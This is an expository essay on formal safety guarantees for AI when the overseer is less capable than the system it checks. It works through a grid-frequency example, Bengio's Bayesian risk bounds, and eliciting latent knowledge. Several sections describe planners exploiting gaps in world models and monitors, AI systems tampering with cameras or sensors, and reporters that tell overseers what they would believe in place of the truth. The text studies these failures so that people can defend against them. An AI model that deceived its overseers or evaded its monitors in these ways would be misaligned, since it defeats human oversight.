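# How safety guarantees for AI fail when the overseer is less capable than the system it checks

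## What a verified-safe AI system is and what it asks of its overseer

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written description of how it should behave. Engineers have applied it to aircraft controllers, processors and operating-system kernels, where a single fault can have serious consequences, and several groups of researchers now want to apply it to advanced AI. It appeals to them because an AI system might be proved to act within limits people have set even if nobody understands its inner workings. But such a proof is about a description of the world, and someone has to write that description and judge whether it is right. This overseer may be a person, a program, a weaker AI or some combination, and may be less capable than the AI system being checked.

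The main alternative is testing. Developers put questions to an AI system, or ask skilled users to provoke bad behaviour, and release the system if they find nothing serious. Testing can expose faults, but finding none is weak evidence that the system is safe on inputs nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

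### World model, specification, verifier

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposed approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification formally states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model. Together they produce a guarantee, either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, that holds if its stated assumptions hold.

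The AI system is a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns past observations and actions into a choice of next action. The world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the odds and can then include every distribution that seems possible. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that someone comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, say below one in ten thousand. Only $m$ represents the real world in this expression, so Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should be an over-approximation, allowing every outcome the real world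 allows and possibly more.

Consider an AI system that keeps an electricity grid in balance. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls from its normal 50 Hz. In Great Britain the frequency should not drop below 49.2 Hz after any credible loss, and at 48.8 Hz customers may be cut off, according to Dyke, in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, an account by the grid operator's director of system operations. How fast it falls depends on inertia, the energy stored in the spinning machines. A very simple world model is the textbook relation

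$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E},$$

where $f_0$ is 50 Hz, $\Delta P$ is the missing power in gigawatts and $E$ is the inertia in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). The operator, NESO, assessed risk at a minimum inertia of 102 GVA·s in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025). With that value a sudden loss of 1 GW makes the frequency fall by about 0.245 Hz per second, so it reaches 49.2 Hz in roughly 3.3 seconds.

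Suppose the AI controller always replaces the lost gigawatt from batteries within 3 seconds. The frequency then falls by at most 0.74 Hz, to 49.26 Hz, which is above the specification's minimum of 49.2 Hz. The proof shows that the controller keeps the frequency at or above this minimum for every loss of up to 1 GW and every inertia of at least 102 GVA·s.

A usable certificate needs far more detail. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) modelled two standard test grids, using differential equations for the generators and their controllers and algebraic equations for the flow of power through the network. A CBF, or control barrier function, turns a safety limit into a condition on each command. Their specification kept frequency within 0.5 Hz of normal and voltage within 5% of its rated value. They computed a region containing every state the modelled grid could reach and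 checked that it contained no forbidden states. For a grid with ten generators, this took about eight minutes and certified that frequency would stay within its limit for 2.5 seconds, with 0.4 Hz to spare, while demand rose by 2%. The method can wrap around an existing controller, including a learned one. But its assumptions are narrow. Demand must stay within about 1% of the forecast, and the equations leave out limiters and deadbands (ranges in which a device stops responding).

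### The gatekeeper

These safeguards protect people only if the check happens before the AI system can act. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the British research funder ARIA, calls the arrangement that ensures this a gatekeeper. People write the world model and the specification with help from AI systems limited to roughly human ability, and human reviewers audit every change. A possibly far more capable AI system then supplies the controller and searches for a proof that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a set bound under every starting condition the world model allows. It delivers the proof as a certificate, a file detailed enough for a simple program to confirm each step. The controller is deployed only if that program accepts the certificate.

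The check can happen once, before deployment, or again before every action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses the second approach for AI agents that use software tools. An agent must supply a proof with any request that affects the protected system, and the operation runs only after the proof passes. Neither approach requires seeing how the AI system reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues say explicitly that the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable, which is why the approach looks promising for systems more capable than their overseers.

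### Three jobs of unequal difficulty

The overseer has to build the world model, write the specification and check the proof. AI systems can draft the first two, but the overseer has to judge the drafts. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, separates validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). Checking the proof is part of verification, while building the world model and writing the specification are closer to validation and can't be done by proof.

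Checking a proof is plainly easier than the AI system's own work. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can confirm the proof without knowing how the prover found it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the prover's task to finding a needle in a haystack and the checker's to confirming that it is a needle. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checker, and that humans need to understand only this code, not the AI system or the proof. Small checkers like this are already used for AI-written mathematics. A more capable prover may produce longer proofs, but the rules for checking them stay the same. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of the ARIA thesis, Ammann argues that the advantage extends to certificates that are themselves neural networks. She gives the example of a neural network that controls a power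 grid. A direct proof that it keeps the grid stable may be out of reach, but an AI system can train a compact mathematical object whose existence implies stability, and checking that object is far easier than finding it.

Nothing comparable exists for the world model, because no program can compare a set of equations with the world itself. People have to gather evidence and argue about it, which is slow even for a grid, where the physics is well understood. NESO submitted its 2025 frequency report in May 2025. The energy regulator, Ofgem, wanted more support for it, and NESO defended the assumptions behind its frequency simulation in a *Supplementary Report* (March 2026). Ofgem approved the policy in May 2026, a year after the submission, according to its page on the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*.

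Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a weaker overseer can still manage the job. The rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so someone who could never follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still write down the rules and check whether a move is legal. By analogy, a world model may be much easier to understand than the AI system that acts in it. The analogy works well where the rules are known and complete, as they are in chess and nearly are in a short stretch of grid operation. It is weaker where the AI system deals with people, markets or ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write accurate enough models of these by hand, and they expect machine learning to supply them. Unlike the rules of chess, the world model must also include every relevant route by which an action can cause harm, and a more capable AI system can use more routes, some of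 which the overseer may never have considered.

The specification varies even more with the application. For the grid, it is a pair of numbers that engineers settled long ago. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, someone has to define harm. One proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss counts an event as harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. This definition is precise enough to use in a proof, but someone must still supply the default and the value of every outcome. An easier substitute, such as the rate of complaints, may track harm well until an AI system starts to optimise against it (Goodhart's law). Writing the specification therefore gets harder as the AI system gets better at planning, because the specification has to be more accurate.

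They reply that AI can also help here, by criticising a draft specification or finding cases on which two drafts disagree. They add that every approach to safety rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those assumptions. Both replies seem right, but the second helps only an overseer who can recognise a wrong assumption. Ammann likewise expects that, as proof search scales up, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will then have to audit with particular care.

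The same division appears in the scales on which Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by the safety they would provide if they worked:

- World models run from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. At level 3 human experts fully audit the model, and at level 4 a proof ties it to the laws of physics.
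- Specifications run from 0 to 7. Level 5 allows an AI to write them, provided that humans audit all the parts, and level 7 would encode everything people want in every context.
- Verifiers run from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Level 9 is a bound that the true probability of failure never exceeds, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for humans to read, which the researchers consider unnecessary when the proof is formal.

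### Silent and loud failures

A verifier is sound if everything it accepts follows from its assumptions, but a sound verifier may also reject claims that are true. If the region that Albustami and colleagues compute avoids the forbidden states, the modelled grid is safe. If the region touches them, the grid may be unsafe, or the calculation may have been too conservative. A sound verifier can also rely on false assumptions. These assumptions belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. For the grid controller, the trusted base includes the equations, the minimum inertia, the largest loss considered, the 49.2 Hz limit, any unverified part of the checker, and the assumption that the controller in service is the one the proof describes. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, it includes the assumption that the formal description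 captures every relevant change during execution, including changes from outside.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the AI system and its overseer on the task that matters for safety, so it has to be judged task by task. An AI system that is vastly better than its overseer at finding proofs does little harm, because a small program can check them. But if it also knows far more about how grids fail, the overseer may be unable to spot a mistake in the trusted base. The gatekeeper design includes such a gap, since Dalrymple limits the AI systems that help write the world model to about human level but allows the system that acts to be strongly superhuman.

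In a silent failure, the system passes the check but is unsafe, and no signal available to the overseer shows it. Suppose the grid's inertia on a windy night is 80 GVA·s, below the 102 GVA·s assumed in the proof. A loss of 1 GW then pulls the frequency down by 0.31 Hz per second. The controller replaces the power after 3 seconds, as proved, but by then the frequency is at 49.06 Hz, well under the limit. Every step of the proof is still valid. The overseer could not have detected the low inertia beforehand from the frequency, which stays near 50 Hz while supply matches demand, whatever the inertia.

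In a loud failure, the overseer finds out in time to respond. The most common loud failure is that no proof is found. Albustami and colleagues could not certify their harsher scenarios, in which the controls lacked the power to keep the system within its limits, and on a larger grid of 140 nodes the preparatory calculation did not finish in practical time. In one arrangement that Dalrymple describes, the verifier must confirm before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the confirmation fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous step's proof already covers this takeover. Falling back in this way makes the system less useful, and some of that loss is unavoidable because a gatekeeper with fixed rules must reject some safe systems (*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, 2026). A more capable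 AI system will find proofs more often, so this kind of loud failure should become rarer as capability rises, but there is no similar reason to expect fewer silent failures.

A monitor can also make failures loud by comparing the running system with the world model and raising an alarm when the two diverge. Dyke reports that during a heatwave in June 2026 the British grid's frequency dropped to 49.66 Hz, below the operator's working range of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz but above the statutory minimum of 49.5 Hz. A working range narrower than the legal one gives staff time to act. A monitor helps only if the mistaken assumption affects something it measures, early enough for a response. On the windy night, an alarm on frequency would sound after the power station had failed, with less than three seconds left. An alarm on inertia would sound hours earlier, but only if someone had already suspected that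 the figure of 102 might be wrong.

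## How a valid proof can rest on a wrong model of the world

A safety proof gives the probability of harm on the condition that its assumptions hold. The overseer needs the probability without that condition, and it can be far higher. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how the two are related for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the danger from high-energy particle colliders. If $H$ means that the harm occurs, $S$ that the argument is sound and $F$ that it is flawed, then

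$$P(H) = P(S)\,P(H \mid S) + P(F)\,P(H \mid F).$$

Suppose a certificate puts the risk of harm at one in a billion, but the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and such a flaw leads to harm one time in a hundred. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A stronger proof that lowered the certified figure to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference to the total.

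Nobody can measure the chance of a flaw precisely, but retractions of scientific papers give a rough idea. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a large biomedical database, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals do. Journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, so this is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Engineers may check a world model more carefully than reviewers check a paper, but their error rate would have to be many orders of magnitude lower before we could trust a figure like one in a billion.

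Ord and colleagues also divide the argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case in hand, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate and the calculations are correct:

$$P(S) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

A proof checker reduces only the risk of errors in the calculations. If there is a 1% chance that the world model is inadequate and a 0.1% chance of a calculation error, eliminating every such error lowers the chance of a flaw from about 1.1% to 1%. That reduction is useful, but a more capable prover can't add to it.

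A second argument can reduce the risk further. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two proofs about the same world model don't have independent flaws, though. If a team doesn't know about one way a grid can fail, it will probably leave it out of both. Even if only one flaw in ten is shared, the chance that both proofs are flawed is about one in 10,000.

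AI differs most from colliders in the remaining factor, $P(H \mid F)$. A mistake in a safety report has no effect on what happens inside a collider, so it may be reasonable to consider disaster unlikely even if the report is wrong. An AI system that plans with a flawed world model, however, may behave differently because of the flaw. If the flaw makes harmful actions look attractive to the system, harm given a flaw could be close to certain, which would raise the total risk in the example from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

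### Small errors and strong search

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubt about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose the specification covers $n$ steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. An AI system that provably meets the specification in the world model also meets it in reality, unless the world model goes wrong somewhere along the way. The probability of completing all $n$ steps without such an error is at least

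$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, this bound is 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. The true probability of staying safe may be much higher, because many errors do no harm. But to promise 99.9% over 10,000 steps, an overseer needs an $\varepsilon$ of about one in ten million. To support that by testing, at the usual 95% confidence, the overseer would have to observe about 30 million independent steps without an error.

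Supporters of the approach suggest certifying a short period at a time and renewing the certificate. Proofs about short periods are easier to find, but ten certificates of 1,000 steps, all from the same world model, carry the same total risk as one certificate of 10,000 steps. Renewal lowers the risk only if the overseer uses the pauses to compare the world model with new observations and correct it.

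Testers might estimate $\varepsilon$ by running ordinary plans and counting how often the world model is wrong, but a bigger problem is that the count depends on which plans they run. Suppose a million plans pass the verifier, and 100 of them are harmful because the world model leaves something out. A plan picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. But a planner picks the plan with the best score, and the omission that lets a harmful plan pass may also raise that plan's score, making the planner more likely to pick it.

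This could easily happen on the grid described earlier. Suppose the AI system also decides which power stations run. In the world model, inertia is at least 102 GVA·s whatever the system does. Keeping machines spinning costs money, so the cheapest plans shut stations down and let wind and batteries supply the power. Some of these plans bring the real inertia well below 102 GVA·s, yet they still pass, and they rank at the top because they are cheap.

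How often the planner chooses a harmful plan then depends on how hard it searches. If every harmful plan outscores every safe one, a planner that compares $k$ randomly drawn plans picks a harmful one with probability $1-(1-10^{-4})^k$:

| Plans compared | Chance of picking a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

The world model and the verifier are the same in every row. Only the planner has improved.

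The table assumes the worst relation between error and score. If the two are unrelated, the risk stays at one in 10,000 however long the planner searches, and if harmful plans tend to score badly, more search makes the system safer. But the worst case seems more likely when respecting a safety limit lowers a plan's score, because a plan that gets around the limit through a gap in the world model then scores higher than one that respects it.

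In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same tendency for optimisation to favour actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically. Other researchers have measured this effect in experiments on over-optimisation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety. One reason is that a learned world model may treat two situations as the same because they lead to the same reward, even though they differ in a way that matters for safety. Such a model could do very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

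The bound still holds despite all this, provided that $\varepsilon$ is a limit for every plan the AI system could choose. A sample of ordinary plans cannot establish such a limit, so the overseer needs an argument that covers all plans at once, using either an over-approximation or a bound that holds across many candidate world models.

### Facts the overseer's world model cannot express

In the grid example, the overseer could fix the world model by adding a variable for inertia, but somebody would first have to notice that it is missing. The AI system may have the relevant information, since it has to predict the consequences of its plans, so an obvious idea is to ask it.

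*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system takes the camera feed and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and the system searches for actions that will earn a good judgment. Some of these actions stop thieves, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks equally good.

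To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a further part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in hard ones. At least two very different reporters fit the easy cases:

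- A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms and answers from that.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator are both right whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same training error. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

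Christiano and colleagues try several ways to tell the two apart with better data, and find a counterexample to each. First, a person could operate the vault, trick other people, and then label what really happened. This catches a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. Second, AI assistants could teach people more about how the vault works. But producing knowledge by training a network may take less work than turning that knowledge into explanations people understand, even with AI assistance. The AI system might then use some effect in the camera's transistors that is still missing from the best human account.

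Finally, people could adopt whichever world model predicts best, even if they would never have found it themselves. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. In that case, people could use it to predict the video but not to label whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that a world model distinguishes.

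A safety proof depends on a specification, which can refer only to what the world model contains. Suppose an AI system is guarding a diamond that the overseer watches through a camera. If the overseer's world model has variables for doors, thieves and the camera picture but none for the contents of the camera's memory, no specification written in its terms can forbid corrupting that memory. The verifier may correctly prove that the diamond stays in view in every future the world model allows, while the AI system carries out a plan that preserves only the picture of the diamond.

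The problem remains if an AI drafts the world model. The AI might write what its reviewers expect to read instead of what it has learned about the world, and reviewers who can judge only the parts they already understand would approve either draft. The specification can't simply refer to the AI system's own beliefs either, because a verifier would need a reliable way to extract them. Dalrymple and colleagues point this out when they consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful.

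In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if the AI system considers it the most probable answer. A sufficiently capable system with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, which suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers. Whether this works depends on the evaluator that judges which answers are true. A system that gives the answers the evaluator would consider true is an evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator to evaluators that aren't people.

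Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the AI system can learn to predict them, every AI system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method does not favor some AI systems over others that perform equally well in training. In their example, an AI system learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict what the engineer would say rather than whether the code is correct. The difference appears only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

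Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even without ontology mismatch. Their second result shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but doesn't estimate how likely one is. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of the AI system, which they recommend for further work. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already done most of the necessary computation. An overseer who sees only correct answers on easy questions can't tell whether the reporter has learned to translate.

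### Loose world models and what they cost

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, thinks that adequate world models are out of reach for most of the dangers people worry about. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not such a system. A verifier would have to simulate a person's entire body for years to predict precisely how a new virus would affect them. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect equations, a simulation would need data about the starting state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

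Nora Ammann replies that a world model has to be accurate but needn't be precise. For example, it can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Incomplete data about the starting state may be enough to set such a limit, and most of the microscopic detail is irrelevant.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the condition that such a simplification has to meet. Each state of the real world corresponds to one or more states of the simplified one. Whenever the real world can move from one state to another, the simplified world must be able to make a corresponding move. If this holds for every step, it holds for any sequence of steps, so a proof that no sequence in the simplified world reaches a forbidden state also holds for the real world. In terms of the earlier bound, $\varepsilon$ is zero for every plan, so even a stronger planner has no errors to exploit.

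A guarantee doesn't require a model detailed enough for exact prediction, which Dickson is right to call hopeless in many domains. Nobody has to simulate the atoms in a generator to show that a grid will stay within its limits, since a lower bound on inertia is enough.

A safer assumption also rules out more controllers. In the grid example, after a loss of 1 GW the controller must replace the power within $0.032E$ seconds, where $E$ is the lowest inertia, in GVA·s, that the world model allows. At 102 GVA·s the limit is about 3.3 seconds, and the three-second controller passes. If the overseer allows for inertia as low as 80, the limit falls to 2.6 seconds and the verifier rejects the controller. It is right to do so, because the real inertia on the windy night described earlier was 80, and the looser world model exposes a failure that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But at 40 GVA·s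 the limit is 1.3 seconds, at 10 it is 0.3, and as the assumed inertia approaches zero no controller can react in time. The world model is then certainly sound, but the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to permit any useful action.

This trade-off is central to the dispute with Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that the three-part framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers worked directly on which threats exist and how serious they are. He has also rejected Ammann's answer, because he doesn't believe that anyone can build sound, non-vacuous over-approximations, except perhaps in closed and well-understood domains, which he says natural language is not. Ammann agrees that the approach is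 a poor fit for chatbots, so they differ mainly over how much of the danger from advanced AI lies in domains where it does fit.

Human behaviour is a good test case because a world model can usefully over-approximate it only in some situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should require safety under all of them. This can work for a self-driving car, but only because there is a physical limit on how fast people run. A pedestrian who can run at most 3 metres per second will be within 6 metres of their starting point after two seconds, and on most roads a car can avoid that whole circle. In a dense crowd, the circles cover the road and the car can't move.

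No one knows of a similar limit on what words can make people do. A sound world model would therefore have to allow for any reaction to any message, and the verifier would have to reject every message. One suggestion is to limit the amount of information instead, assuming that any message shorter than some number of bits is safe. Ammann describes a strict version for problems with a single right answer. The AI system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, so its only choice is whether to reply, which is one bit. This could be useful for some problems in mathematics and engineering, though the system might still send extra information through the timing of its reply. It rules out conversation, since even a 50-character sentence takes 400 bits in ordinary text encoding, and nobody has established how many bits are safe. Hatfield-Dodds therefore seems to be right about human psychology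 for now.

His other example is DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and that the proof would require quantum chemistry far beyond what is now possible. Ammann thinks an over-approximation could avoid most of these problems. The verifier would reject any sequence coding for a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell, even though this would rule out some useful gene therapies.

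Such a check would be cautious about which proteins could act in this way, but it covers only one way DNA might do harm. A sequence that was dangerous for another reason would pass, with a valid proof. An overseer can make a world model more cautious by widening the range of each variable, but this doesn't account for a missing variable. Defenders of the original proposal have since described a more modest version, in which the machine checks each order against a list that a biosafety board has approved. Those checks are easy to verify, but safety then depends on the board's judgment.

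Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most concerning AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. That seems right, but the accurate model would be inside the AI system. To use it in a proof, the overseer would have to extract it in a form that people can understand and audit, which is the problem that Christiano and colleagues describe. A more capable AI system makes it more certain that a good world model exists, but probably also makes that model harder for the overseer to read.

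### Checking the world model while the system runs

If the overseer can't be sure of the world model in advance, a run-time monitor can provide a second defence by handing control to a simpler backup when it raises an alarm. The monitor can test some of the assumptions behind a conditional guarantee, though, as critics have remarked, it would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional. If it catches nine errors in ten early enough to prevent harm, it reduces the effective $\varepsilon$ in the earlier example from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the bound after 10,000 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

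A monitor can miss an error even when it measures the right quantity. Suppose the world model's predictions are off by a tenth of the standard deviation of a sensor's readings. The monitor needs about 900 independent readings before their average differs from the prediction by three standard errors, and the damage may be done by then. Making the monitor more sensitive causes more false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm on only one check in 10,000 will interrupt the system about nine times a day, and operators will be tempted to turn the sensitivity down.

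Over-approximation makes errors in the world model harder to detect. If a world model predicts a range of outcomes, only an observation outside that range can contradict it, so the wider the range, the less a monitor can detect. If the model allows people to react in any way, no human reaction will trigger the monitor. This does no harm where the model covers everything. But if it has wide ranges for some variables and omits others, the wide ranges may hide the effects of the omitted ones.

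In the vault example, a monitor that compares predictions with observations can't detect the error, however sensitive it is. The AI system chose its actions because the predictor expected the camera to show a diamond, and the camera does show one. More sensors help if the AI system can't influence them, and Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent ones. They don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently capable system may find a plan that makes all the sensors give misleading readings together. A monitor also can't detect a wrong specification. If the specification asks for a picture of a diamond when the owner wanted the diamond itself, the owner can lose the diamond even when everything goes exactly as predicted.

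Even if an alarm reveals in time that the world model is wrong, switching to the backup controller may not be safe, because the proof that the backup can bring the system to safety normally uses the same model. The backup is more trustworthy when it depends on fewer assumptions, as when a machine can simply switch off. A power grid can't use shutdown as its backup, because losing power is one of the harms the specification is meant to prevent.

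Search can find the harmful plans that a monitor misses, much as it can find those that a verifier misses. Suppose that, of the 100 harmful plans among the million certified ones, a monitor would catch 90 in time. An interrupted plan doesn't finish its task, so a planner that takes interruptions into account will give those 90 a low score. If the other ten still outscore every safe plan, a planner that compares 10,000 plans picks a harmful one 9.5% of the time, compared with 63% without the monitor. If it compares 100,000, it picks a harmful one 63% of the time even with the monitor.

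## Risk bounds for an overseer that does not know which world model is true

An overseer who isn't sure which world model is right can keep several and guard against the one that predicts the most harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to derive an upper bound on the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. A guardrail program computes the bound before each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

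Each candidate world model, or theory, predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories goes wrong whenever the correct one is in the minority. Acting on the highest predicted probability of harm avoids this, because the true probability can't exceed it. But a large set of theories will probably include one that predicts disaster from every action, so the overseer needs a rule for ignoring theories that the evidence has discredited.

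### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior weight $P(\tau)$. After observing data $D$, the overseer multiplies this weight by the probability that the theory gave to those data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}.$$

The overseer then ranks the theories by this posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The risk bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory the overseer keeps.

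Suppose the AI system that runs the electricity grid proposes a winter schedule, and harm means the frequency falls below 49.2 Hz at least once. The overseer has three theories about the grid's inertia. In theory A, inertia never falls below 102 GVA·s. In theory B, it occasionally falls slightly lower. In theory C, it drops to 80 GVA·s on windy nights when the schedule shuts power stations down.

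| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Share of the weight at or above its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 |

The weighted average of the three harm probabilities is about 0.015. With $\alpha = 0.05$, theory C drops off the list and the bound is 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.01$, all three theories stay and the bound is 0.6. Given the same evidence, an overseer who tolerates a 5% risk would approve the schedule with $\alpha = 0.05$ and reject it with $\alpha = 0.01$.

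The value of $\alpha$ also determines how far the overseer can rely on the bound. Bengio and colleagues prove a result that applies when

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ is its prior weight. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual probability of harm never exceeds the bound, whatever the action and however long the system runs. If the three theories started with equal weights, $\alpha = 0.01$ gives this assurance with a confidence of just under 97%, and $\alpha = 0.05$ with just under 85%.

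The proof tracks the weight of the true theory. Misleading data can lower this weight for a while, but its reciprocal never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a share price from which no investor can expect to profit. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, and this minimum is more than $\alpha$. Since all the weights add up to 1, a weight above $\alpha$ keeps the theory on the list, so the highest harm probability on the list is at least as high as the true one.

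This improves on the single world model of the previous section because the assurance covers every possible action at once. The assurance fails only if the true theory drops off the list, and that doesn't depend on which action the AI system proposes next. A planner could compare 100,000 schedules without weakening the bound, provided the guardrail computes the bound exactly.

The bound can make the system less useful because the overseer has to set $\alpha$ cautiously, without knowing the prior weight of the true theory. With 1,000 equally weighted theories and $\delta$ at 1%, $\alpha$ must be below one in 100,000, so a theory that the evidence has almost ruled out can still block an action. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the system,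 but they leave open how to limit the loss of usefulness.

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior converges on the true theory and a simpler bound holds. After enough observations, the overseer needs to consult only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and an acting AI system doesn't produce independent data, because its actions affect what it observes next.

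### If the true theory is missing

Suppose theory C is true but nobody thought of it, so its prior weight is zero. Then no positive $\alpha$ can satisfy the condition. Theories A and B share the whole posterior, with weights of about 0.92 and 0.08. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 0.02, although the real probability of harm is 0.6.

An overseer who had considered all three theories and set $\alpha$ to 0.05 would get the same 0.02. That overseer has an assurance at almost 85% confidence, while the one who never thought of theory C has none, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes them. The weighted average even looks better without C, falling from about 0.015 to 0.003.

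More data may not help if the true theory is missing from the overseer's list. When the observations are independent, the posterior moves towards the listed theories that predict them best. A theory can predict thousands of ordinary nights better than the others and still be badly wrong about windy nights with few power stations running. The overseer gets a warning if every theory on the list predicts the records poorly. But if many stations have always been running on windy nights, the records contain no sign of this error.

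The overseer could add a theory called "something else" to its list, but that theory would need a harm probability. Setting the probability to 1 blocks every action for as long as the theory stays on the list, and any lower figure is a guess about what the overseer doesn't know.

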